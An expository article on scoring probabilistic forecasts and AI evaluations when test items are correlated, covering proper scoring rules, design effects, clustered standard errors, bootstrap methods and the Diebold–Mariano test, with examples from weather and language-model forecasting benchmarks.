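# Scoring forecasts and AI evaluations when the test items are correlated

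## What an average score measures, and what correlation changes

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened. Meteorologists developed much of the method, and in the last few years AI researchers have adopted it to measure how well language models predict events. A forecaster gives a probability for each of many questions. Each forecast is scored once the outcome is known, and the forecaster's grade is the average of those scores. Tests of AI capability work in much the same way, but they use tasks instead of questions and usually score each one as pass or fail. An item is a question or task that receives a score.

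An average score is easy to interpret when the items are unrelated, but items are often related. One polling error can move the result in a dozen states on the same night, and an AI system that lacks one skill may fail every task that needs it. A shared cause is a factor that nobody has observed yet and that moves the outcomes of several items together. Shared causes make some properties of the average worse and leave others unchanged.

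### Scoring one probability

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no question is a number p between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)², so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had long complained that verification schemes tempted them to state something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, offered a score that removes the temptation, and tried it on ten forecasts of rain. They scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

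The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. The 0.9 forecast scores log 0.9 = −0.11 if right and log 0.1 = −2.30 if wrong. A forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Many papers flip the sign of the log score so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both conventions are in use.

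Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper, meaning that no other report does as well. To see this, let q be the forecasters' belief and p the number they report.

- **Brier score.** The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term contains p, and it vanishes only at p = q.
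- **Log score.** The expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), so it rises until p = q and falls after that.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. With the absolute difference between p and y, someone who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the score rewards exaggeration. The fraction of forecasts on the right side of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

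The leftover term q(1 − q) is the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows the true probability q: 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.01 for an event with a 99% chance. An average score therefore depends heavily on which questions went into it, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, allow direct comparison only between forecasters who faced exactly the same set. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, follow that rule by giving six language models the same 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models averaged between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. For each pair of models, Li, Li and Cong also averaged the difference in score across questions.

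Calibration is a separate property, which a forecaster has if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a weather forecaster can get it by repeating the local average every day. But it is hard to check when events share a cause. If twenty events will either all happen or all fail to happen, a forecaster who honestly gives each one 70% will see a frequency of either 100% or zero.

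### Covariance and correlation

The covariance of two quantities X and Y is the expected product of their deviations from their means, Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − μX)(Y − μY)]. It is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities.

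*Covariance and Correlation* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), a reading for an MIT course, gives a simple example of correlation from a shared cause. In three flips of a fair coin, X is the number of heads in the first two flips and Y is the number in the last two. The middle flip counts towards both, and that overlap alone produces a covariance of 1/4 and a correlation of 1/2.

Zero correlation does not guarantee independence. If X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, then X and its square have zero correlation, even though X determines its square. For a single pair of yes-or-no outcomes, however, zero correlation does mean independence.

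### Correlated outcomes, correlated score differences, correlated forecasters

People say that "the forecasts are correlated" and mean quite different things by it.

Calling test items correlated may mean that their outcomes depend on each other. If it is raining on one street, it is probably raining on the next, because the same front is passing over both. This dependence would exist even if nobody made a forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting the American politics of 2025, who faces many questions whose answers all depend on one presidential election. The dependence is even stronger when a test repeats a question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a language-model forecasting system, describes a set of 322 market questions, each posed as of five different dates, which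 makes 1,610 items but at most 322 separate outcomes.

Score differences can also depend on each other. Suppose two commuters guess every morning whether the bus will be late, and only one has read the notice about roadworks. That commuter may win on all five days, but the wins reflect one piece of knowledge. When comparing two forecasters, this is the dependence that matters, and it can be much weaker than the dependence between outcomes. With forecasts a₁ and a₂ from one person and b₁ and b₂ from the other, the covariance of the two Brier differences is 4(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) times the covariance of the outcomes. If the forecasters agree on either question, the product is zero however strongly the outcomes are correlated. The formula holds the forecasts fixed. Across a wider pool of questions, one forecaster's better knowledge of a topic can link the differences even when the outcomes are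 independent. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) makes the related argument that, for economic forecasts, subtracting the scores removes any component of loss that affects both forecasters equally, so the difference can be well behaved even when the separate scores are not.

The errors of different forecasters can also be correlated. For example, two friends who check the same weather app may both leave their umbrellas at home on the same rainy afternoon. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, Diebold and Mariano (1995) distinguished this from correlation over time and designed their test of equal accuracy to allow for both.

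Dependence between forecasters is easy to overestimate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and he concluded that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise". But he measured error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can correlate even when forecasts are independent. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who know nothing and guess independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would show an error correlation of about 0.86. The 0.77 should therefore not be compared with zero, and it does not by itself show that the models reason alike.

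Better evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with a third if models picked randomly among the three wrong options. The more accurate the two models, the more often their mistakes matched.

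When forecasters' errors are correlated, averaging several models cancels less of the error. But the correlation helps when comparing two models, because the variance of the difference between their scores falls as the covariance rises. Li and colleagues report that their models' squared errors correlate at 0.62 on average on the later half of their questions, which settled on or after 30 June 2025. If two models' scores are equally variable, a correlation of that size reduces the variance of their difference to 38% of what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

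### The expected average stays put and its variance moves

Expectations add whether or not the quantities are independent, but variances generally don't. Harvard Statistics 110's *Lecture 21* uses this difference to explain why covariance is needed. For two quantities, Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y).

Two fair coins can illustrate the effect of correlation. In one case they land independently, and in the other they always land alike. A forecaster wrongly believes that both coins favour heads and gives each a 0.7 probability of landing heads. The squared error is then 0.09 for each head and 0.49 for each tail.

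| Result | Average Brier score | Chance if independent | Chance if always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.09 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One of each | 0.29 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0.49 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The expected average score is 0.29 whether the coins are independent or linked. The variance of the average is 0.02 when they are independent and 0.04 when they are linked. The score on a single coin also has a variance of 0.04, so adding a second, linked coin doesn't make the average more precise. Statisticians describe this loss using the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. For the two linked coins, it is one.

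An average over correlated items is still an unbiased measure of expected performance, and a forecaster who wants the best expected average should still state an honest probability for every item. But correlation can make the margin of error too small. Li and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling individual markets, which treats each market as a separate piece of evidence. By that method, Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009. Drawing 3,000 markets from more than 600,000 probably leaves fewer near-duplicates, but if several markets depend on the same match or the same week's bitcoin price, and the models disagree in the same direction on all of them, the interval will be too narrow.

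Correlated outcomes do not always widen the spread of the average score. If the forecaster had said 0.7 for one coin and 0.3 for the other, the linked coins would always give an average of 0.29, because one forecast would score 0.09 and the other 0.49. A forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every flip, whether or not the coins are linked. In general, the covariance of two Brier scores equals (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) times the covariance of the outcomes. Positive correlation between outcomes therefore widens the spread when the forecasts are on the same side of 0.5, as they tend to be when they all rest on one view about a shared cause.

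### Same marginals, same score

A marginal forecast is a probability for one item. A joint forecast is a probability distribution over the combined outcomes of several items. Item-by-item scoring uses only marginal forecasts.

In the two-coin example, two forecasters must give their probabilities before either coin lands. Anna thinks the coins are independent and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Boris thinks they always land alike, so he gives 0.5 to two heads, 0.5 to two tails and 0 to the mixed results. Both give each coin a 0.5 chance of heads, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69 on every coin, whether the coins are independent or always land alike. One of them is badly wrong about how the coins behave, but scoring each coin separately will never show which, however often the experiment is repeated. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and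 colleagues, 2021) uses the same pair of probability tables to contrast a coin known to be fair with one that always lands the same way, though which way is unknown.

Two agents can agree about every single item and still differ enormously about the items taken together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a coin. One agent thinks the coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads on each toss, independently of the others. Another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Both give any single toss a one-third chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

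Ignoring correlation can lead to worse decisions. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a customer who has one of two tastes, without knowing which. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the customer. Two others have only a 50% chance each, but one would almost certainly please a customer with the first taste, and the other a customer with the second. Ranking films by their marginal probabilities selects the 62% pair, which leaves a chance of more than 10% that the customer likes neither film. With the 50% pair, the customer will almost certainly like at least one.

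Trained systems can also score almost equally on single predictions but differ widely on joint ones. Osband and colleagues tested seven ways of training neural networks on small artificial classification problems, measuring how far each fell short, in log score, of a forecaster who knew the process that generated the data. The shortfalls ranged from 0.122 to 0.130 on single predictions and from 0.947 to 1.375 on joint predictions for ten inputs. A plain network and one kind of ensemble both scored 0.129 on single predictions, but on joint predictions the network scored 1.367 and the ensemble 1.015. When the systems then had to choose actions and learn from the results, their success was closely related to the quality of their joint predictions and had no significant relation to the quality of their single predictions.

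## How much information correlated items carry

Two coins that always land the same way give a scorer no more information than one coin. Most related items are less strongly correlated, so a set of them usually carries more information than one independent item but less than the same number of independent items. The exact amount depends on how strongly the scores are correlated and, when comparing two forecasters, on where they disagree.

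### The effective sample size and its ceiling

Suppose that n scores all have variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Independent scores would give σ²/n. The expression in brackets is therefore the design effect, which is the variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if the items were independent. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

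effective size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The effective sample size is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. A hundred items with r = 0.1 have a design effect of 10.9, so they carry about as much information as 9 independent items.

The variance also equals rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. The second term comes from variation specific to each item and shrinks as n grows, but the first comes from the shared cause, and averaging does not reduce it. The effective size therefore never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 when r is 0.1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which applies the formula to repeated answers from a language model, gives the value of the n-th answer as (1 − r)/[1 + (n − 1)r]². At r = 0.1, the tenth answer is worth about a quarter of an independent one, and the hundredth is worth less than 1% of one.

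Solving the formula for the number of items shows that an evaluator needs k(1 − r)/(1 − kr) items to reach an effective size of k. At r = 0.1, that means 9 items for an effective size of 5, 81 items for 9, and 891 items for 9.9. No number of items is enough for 10. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this threshold for people's judgments of chatbot answers. In the public comparisons it examined, however, prompts repeated so rarely that allowing for correlation barely changed the margins of error.

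In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds similar to this ceiling for someone who combines several estimates with related errors. They called the bounds "remarkably low".

### Clusters of related items

Items in a test set are usually correlated because of several shared causes, each affecting some of the items. A cluster is a group of items expected to be correlated, such as questions on one event or tasks from one family. If every cluster has m items, with correlation r between items in the same cluster and none between clusters, each item is correlated with only m − 1 others and the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r.

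Twenty clusters of five items, each cluster about one event, have a design effect of 3 at r = 0.5, so the hundred items carry as much information as about 33 independent items. Arranged as fifty pairs with the same correlation, they would carry as much as about 67. Writing more questions about the same twenty events cannot raise the effective sample size above 20/0.5 = 40, so exceeding 40 requires questions about new events.

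The idea comes from survey sampling. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* credits the statistician Leslie Kish with coining the term "design effect" in 1965. Listing and visiting households scattered across a country costs too much, so survey organisations pick a limited number of areas and interview several households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the extra interviews add less information. According to Kalton and colleagues, r is near zero for age and sex and perhaps 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables, but it can be high for access to a clinic, because either everyone in a village has access or no one does.

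Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. With 500 items per cluster and r = 0.01, the design effect is about 6. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI advice on industrial maintenance, has a much higher correlation, near 0.9, with about 45 questions per cluster, and reports an effective size of only about 130. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

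When clusters differ in size, m should be the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. The plain average is too small because most items are in the larger clusters. Kalton and colleagues give an example with five areas that supply 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The average is 20 but the corrected value is 26, which raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25 at r = 0.05. Kish had proposed a version of the design effect formula that also allows for unequal weights, based largely on intuition. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, later derived it from a model with equal correlation inside clusters and none between them. They found that it gives an upper bound on the true design effect when clusters are of equal size.

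### Score differences and where forecasters disagree

To compare two forecasters, an analyst needs the variance of the average score difference, and so the correlation between the differences. Let p_i be the first forecaster's probability for item i, q_i the second's, and Y_i the outcome. The difference in Brier score is

D_i = (p_i − Y_i)² − (q_i − Y_i)² = p_i² − q_i² − 2(p_i − q_i)Y_i.

The squared outcome cancels, which leaves a linear function of Y_i. Once both forecasts are in, only the outcome can vary, which gives the covariance formula from the previous section:

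Cov(D_i, D_j) = 4(p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j) Cov(Y_i, Y_j).

Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, use this linearity to build confidence intervals for comparing forecasts. It holds for the log score too. There the slope is the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log[p/(1 − p)], and the covariance is

[logodds(p_i) − logodds(q_i)] × [logodds(p_j) − logodds(q_j)] × Cov(Y_i, Y_j).

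The two scores weight disagreements differently. The gap between 0.98 and 0.99 is the same size as the gap between 0.50 and 0.51 for the Brier score, but about 18 times as wide in log-odds.

Suppose ten yes-or-no questions have equally variable outcomes with a correlation of 0.3 for every pair, and two forecasters disagree by 0.1 on every question. If the first forecaster gives the higher probability on all ten, the differences between their Brier scores also have a correlation of 0.3, and the ten questions carry as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent questions. If the first forecaster is higher on five and lower on five, a shared cause that pushes every outcome towards "yes" helps the first forecaster on five questions and hurts on the other five, so the effects cancel. Of the 45 pairs of Brier differences, 20 then have a correlation of +0.3 and 25 have −0.3. The effective-size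 formula still works with the average correlation when the variances are equal, and here it gives 10/0.7, or about 14.

| Questions on which the first forecaster is higher | Average correlation of score differences | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.02 | 8.5 |
| 6 of 10 | −0.02 | 12.2 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.03 | 14.3 |

A question set therefore has no single effective size. The same ten questions can carry as much information as three independent questions for one pair of forecasters and as much as fourteen for another. Switching from the Brier score to the log score can also change the effective size. Likewise, Kalton and colleagues stress that each estimate from a survey has its own design effect.

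The effective size also depends on which statistic is computed. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) constructs pairs of values between 0 and 1 in which the second value is equally likely to be a copy of the first or 1 minus the first. The correlation is zero, so the average has the same variance as it would if the values were independent. But the variance of the number of values below 0.9 is 44% higher than under independence. Someone who reports the share of items that score above a threshold therefore can't use the design effect of the mean score.

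A large effective size also doesn't guarantee a broad comparison. If two forecasters give the same forecast on nine of ten questions, every covariance is zero and the effective size is ten, but the comparison depends on the outcome of only one question.

If one forecaster knows a topic better than the other, the differences between their scores can also be correlated across items on that topic. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020), which compares economic forecasts from the OECD and the IMF, shows how common factors in two forecasters' errors can carry over into the differences between their squared or absolute errors, so subtracting scores doesn't always remove them. An analyst therefore usually has to estimate the dependence among these differences from the scores.

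### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

A clustered standard error allows any correlation inside clusters and assumes none between them. With D̄ for the average difference over all n items, the formula is

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (D_ic − D̄) )² ],

where D_ic is the difference on item i of cluster c. For each cluster, add up the deviations from the average and square the total. Then add the squares, take the root and divide by n. Squaring the total brings in every cross-product between items of the same cluster, and so picks up their correlation without anyone having to specify r.

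Suppose two forecasters answer twelve questions, three on each of four events. The first forecaster's advantage is 0.06 on each question about the first event, −0.02 on each about the second, 0.04 on each about the third and zero on each about the fourth, for an average of 0.02. If the twelve results are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.009 and the advantage looks real. The standard error clustered by event is about 0.016, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

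In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this formula for language model tests, where he found clustered standard errors up to three times as large as the ordinary ones. Each cluster counts as one observation if the scores inside it match perfectly, while uncorrelated scores give close to the ordinary standard error, and partly correlated scores give a result in between.

Economists have used the method for decades. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives its two main conditions, which are that the analyst knows which items belong together and that clusters are independent of each other. When the regression estimates only an average, the paper's formula for a coefficient reduces to the one above, except for a small-sample correction that multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters.

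The cluster bootstrap gives much the same answer by simulation. The analyst draws G clusters at random from the G in the data, allowing repeats, keeps all the items in each cluster drawn, and computes the average difference in the new set. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of these averages gives the margin of error. Resampling single items would break up the clusters and lose the correlation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the cluster bootstrap for questions that share a passage and for repeated answers to one question. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI systems on questions about future events, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate confidence.

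Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the central limit theorem already justifies a formula for how much such an average varies. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as a median or a ranking.

### Where clustering goes wrong

The formula needs many clusters because it estimates the variation between clusters only from those in the data. With few clusters, it tends to give too small a standard error. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the standard error is exactly zero. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites the econometricians Cameron and Miller for a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

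Many published studies have fewer than 50 clusters. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) lists economic studies with 11, 16 and 30. Other methods work better with so few. MacKinnon and colleagues report that, of the three versions of the standard error in common use, the one based on leaving out one cluster at a time typically gives the most reliable tests, though it can be too cautious. For regressions they also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in place and randomly changes the signs of its errors.

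For an average score difference, the wild bootstrap amounts to giving the cluster totals random signs and counting how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Four clusters allow only 16 patterns of signs, and the real pattern and its opposite always give averages equally far from zero, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The advantage in the four-event example could not have been significant at the 5% level under this test, however large it was. A result can reach significance at the 10% level with five clusters and at the 5% level with six.

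Wrongly drawn clusters are hard to detect. Suppose an analyst puts questions about the Senate in one cluster and questions about tariffs in another, and a presidential election then decides many questions in both. The clustered standard error formula treats the correlation between the two clusters as zero, so the standard error will probably be too small. Merging the clusters fixes this, but having fewer clusters makes the estimate of the standard error noisier. Questions that resolve one after another also have serial correlation, which grouping by topic doesn't capture.

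Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to cluster depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatments, not on correlation alone. Li and colleagues, for example, took 3,000 markets from more than 600,000 on Polymarket. Markets drawn individually at random are independent evidence of which model did better on the whole pool, given how those markets actually resolved, so that comparison needs no clustering. But most people who read a leaderboard want to know which model forecasts better in general. For that question, it matters that the outcomes could have gone differently and that a shared cause would have changed many of them at once.

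The worst case is a shock common to every item. Suppose each score difference is the sum of the forecaster's true average advantage, a shock S that is the same for all items, and item-specific noise. The shock shifts the observed average by S. Subtracting that average from each score difference removes S, so no formula based on the resulting deviations can detect it. The bootstrap can't detect it either, because every resampled set contains the same S.

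*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of events that all have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Given that probability, the events are independent. A forecaster who can't tell which it is should say 1/2 every time. A rival who says 3/4 every time has an expected Brier score 0.0625 worse, but the average difference between their scores never settles near that expected value. Over 1,000 events, the rival scores about 0.0625 better if the hidden probability is 3/4 and about 0.19 worse if it is 1/4.

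In the first case, resampling the events would give an interval of roughly 0.049 to 0.076 for the rival's advantage, which looks precise but is on the wrong side of zero. Because the outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the thousand events carry only about as much information as four independent ones, but you couldn't tell this from the thousand scores.

The obvious remedy is to collect several batches, each with its own shock, and treat each batch as a cluster, but that can take years. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) note that success on many economic variables at once may come from "one good judgment" about a global factor, and they use a model to separate common factors from the errors specific to each variable. With enough variables, they can then compare forecasters within a single period. But the comparison is conditional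 on the factor that actually occurred, so it can't show that a forecaster who read one crisis correctly would read the next one correctly too.

### Weighting the items

Weighting every item equally is not always the most precise way to average them. Let V be the covariance matrix of the scores, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and let **1** be a column of ones. Among weights that add up to one, those with the smallest variance are

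w = V⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀV⁻¹**1**).

With these weights, every item has the same covariance with the weighted average. If one item had a higher covariance than another, moving a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the average's variance.

Suppose three scores have equal variance. Two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The best weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, so the two correlated scores together count for little more than the independent one. Using these weights instead of equal ones raises the effective size from 1.9 to 2.1. If all the variances are equal and every pair of items has the same correlation, the best weights are equal, so weighting cannot raise the effective size above the 1/r ceiling.

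V is rarely known, because a hundred items have 4,950 covariances and each question resolves only once. An analyst can assume a simple pattern, such as one value of r inside all clusters, but MacKinnon and colleagues warn that this needs much stronger assumptions than clustered standard errors do. Errors in V can matter a great deal. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, which derives a way to merge several experts' views, finds the result "quite sensitive" to how dependent the experts are.

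Some of the weights may be negative. If one score has twice the standard deviation of another and their correlation is 0.9, the best weights are about −0.57 for the more variable score and 1.57 for the other. These weights are legitimate for estimating an average but would be absurd as a grading rule, because a forecaster could raise the grade by doing badly on the item with the negative weight.

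The covariance of two forecasters' score differences across items depends on their forecasts, so the best weights for one pair of forecasters will generally be wrong for another. If organisers computed the weights from the forecasts, competitors could influence the weights. Any unequal weighting also changes what the average measures if forecasters are better at some topics than others.

Giving each cluster the same total weight avoids most of these problems, because it requires knowing only which items belong together. With clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 items and r = 0.5, weighting the five clusters equally raises the effective size from 7.4, the value when all hundred items have equal weight, to 9.4, which is almost exactly what the best weights achieve. At r = 0.05, weighting items equally does about as well. Metaculus's weights on related questions are a rougher adjustment of the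 same kind.

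## Questions that resolve in sequence and questions that resolve together

Take again the thousand events that share one hidden probability, either 1/4 or 3/4. If forecasters must answer all the questions on the same day, the best answer to each is 1/2. Now suppose the outcomes are just as correlated, but forecasters answer one question at a time and learn each result before answering the next. Eight successes in the first ten events favour 3/4 over 1/4 by 729 to 1. A forecaster who still says 1/2 on the eleventh question has made a mistake, and one who says 3/4 deserves credit.

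### Why surprises in a sequence are uncorrelated

Let D_t be the difference between two forecasters' scores on question t, and suppose both forecast it after question t − 1 resolved. The argument has four steps.

1. Let A_t be the expected value of D_t given both forecasts and everything that has happened so far. This is the conditional advantage on question t.
2. The surprise is U_t = D_t − A_t. Its expected value is zero whatever happened earlier. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale difference sequence. Its running total is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.
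3. By the time of question t, any earlier surprise U_s is a known number. Given the past, the expected value of U_s × U_t is therefore U_s × 0 = 0.
4. All the covariances between surprises are zero, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as it would be for independent questions.

The outcomes don't have to be independent. If it rains after 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, rain on consecutive days has a correlation of 0.6. When two forecasts, p_t and q_t, are compared by Brier score, the surprise in the score difference is −2(p_t − q_t)(Y_t − π_t), where Y_t is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and π_t is the chance of rain given the past. Since π_t already accounts for yesterday's weather, Y_t − π_t is uncorrelated with whether it rained yesterday.

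Lai and colleagues turn this into a confidence interval. With many questions, the average score difference is approximately normal around the average conditional advantage, and its variance depends on π_t(1 − π_t). Because π_t is unknown, they replace this product with its largest possible value, 1/4. The resulting interval is conservative and can be wider than necessary. If the true chance of rain is 10% every day, the interval is 1.67 times as wide as it needs to be.

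The interval estimates the average of A_t over the questions that forecasters faced. When the hidden probability is 3/4, the rival does have an advantage by this measure. The resampling interval for the thousand events is therefore correct for this run, although it was misleading about all possible runs. It gives no information about runs in which the hidden probability is 1/4. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, make the same distinction between having done better and going to do better. Concluding that a forecaster will do better requires assuming that the future will resemble the past.

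### Questions that are open at the same time

When two questions are open at the same time, forecasters answer each one without knowing the surprise on the other. A shared cause that emerges before the questions resolve can push both surprises in the same direction, so their covariance is no longer zero.

An analyst could still put simultaneous questions in an arbitrary order and condition each on the results before it. The algebra would work again, but it would estimate a different quantity. Suppose two coins always land alike, and the first lands heads. The second is then certain to land heads, so a forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.7 on both coins would count as truly better on the second coin than one who said 0.5, even though the 0.7 forecaster's better scores on both coins came from a single piece of luck.

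Lai and colleagues treat simultaneous events as independent given their true probabilities, and argue that this accounts for dependence between places. This works for the thousand events, which are linked only by the hidden probability, but not for the coins, which always match even though each has a true probability of 1/2. The assumption can be made to hold by defining the "true" probability after the shared cause is known, but then the comparison covers only that one realisation of the cause.

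Overlapping horizons raise the same problem. If forecasters predict three months ahead at the end of every month, the January forecast depends on events from February to April and the February forecast on events from March to May, so they share March and April. The January and March forecasts share only April, and the January and April forecasts share no months. In general, the errors of ideal forecasts made h steps ahead can be correlated only up to lag h − 1, a rule that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits to Diebold and Mariano. If real forecasters are slow to learn, their errors stay correlated for longer.

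Conditioning just before the outcome avoids the problem of overlap, but it can favor a forecast because of events nobody could have foreseen. Lai and colleagues use this method on US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. One-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125, and two-day forecasts were worse by 0.021, plus or minus 0.010. Each further day of lead time, up to seven, added between 0.007 and 0.020. These intervals measure how close each forecast came to the chance of rain on the eve of the day in question. Suppose two forecasters give rain next Sunday 0.2 and 0.4, and an unforeseeable storm then raises the chance to 0.9. By this measure the forecast of 0.4 was better, even if there was little reason for it at the time.

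For forecasts made several steps ahead, Choe and Ramdas condition instead on what was known when the forecasters answered. This is usually a fairer test of skill, but it leaves the storm's effect in the error term, including for the Monday and Tuesday forecasts.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano's test of equal accuracy estimates the remaining correlation from the scores. For n forecasts made h steps ahead, the statistic is

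DM = D̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1}),

where D̄ is the average score difference, γ₀ its variance on a single question, and γ_k the covariance between differences k questions apart. V is the long-run variance. If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the analyst rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. With h = 1 there are no covariances to add and the test is essentially an ordinary t-test.

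The test concerns the long-run mean of the score difference rather than its average over the observed questions, so it needs stronger assumptions. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists them: the differences are stationary (their mean and covariances don't change over time), their dependence is weak, and their average follows a central limit theorem. A forecaster who improves halfway through the questions violates stationarity.

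Small samples cause further trouble. A standard correction, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment, multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 24 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the factor is 0.52, so the correction roughly halves the statistic. The estimate of V can even be negative, which leaves no statistic to compute. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently with forecasts made several steps ahead. Giving less weight to the more distant covariances, as the common Bartlett method does, keeps the estimate from going negative.

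### The cost of serial correlation

The long-run variance also gives an effective sample size. Suppose score differences on neighbouring questions have a correlation of a, those two apart a², those three apart a³, and so on. Then

V/γ₀ = 1 + 2(a + a² + a³ + …) = (1 + a)/(1 − a),

and for large n the effective size is n(1 − a)/(1 + a). A hundred weekly questions with a = 0.5 carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. With a = 0.2 the figure is 67, and with a = 0.8 it is 11. Positive correlation of this kind is typical in macroeconomic forecasting, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026).

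This is still a milder problem than a cause common to all the questions, because the effective sample size grows without limit as more weeks are added. Distant weeks are almost unrelated, so two hundred weeks give twice the effective sample size of one hundred.

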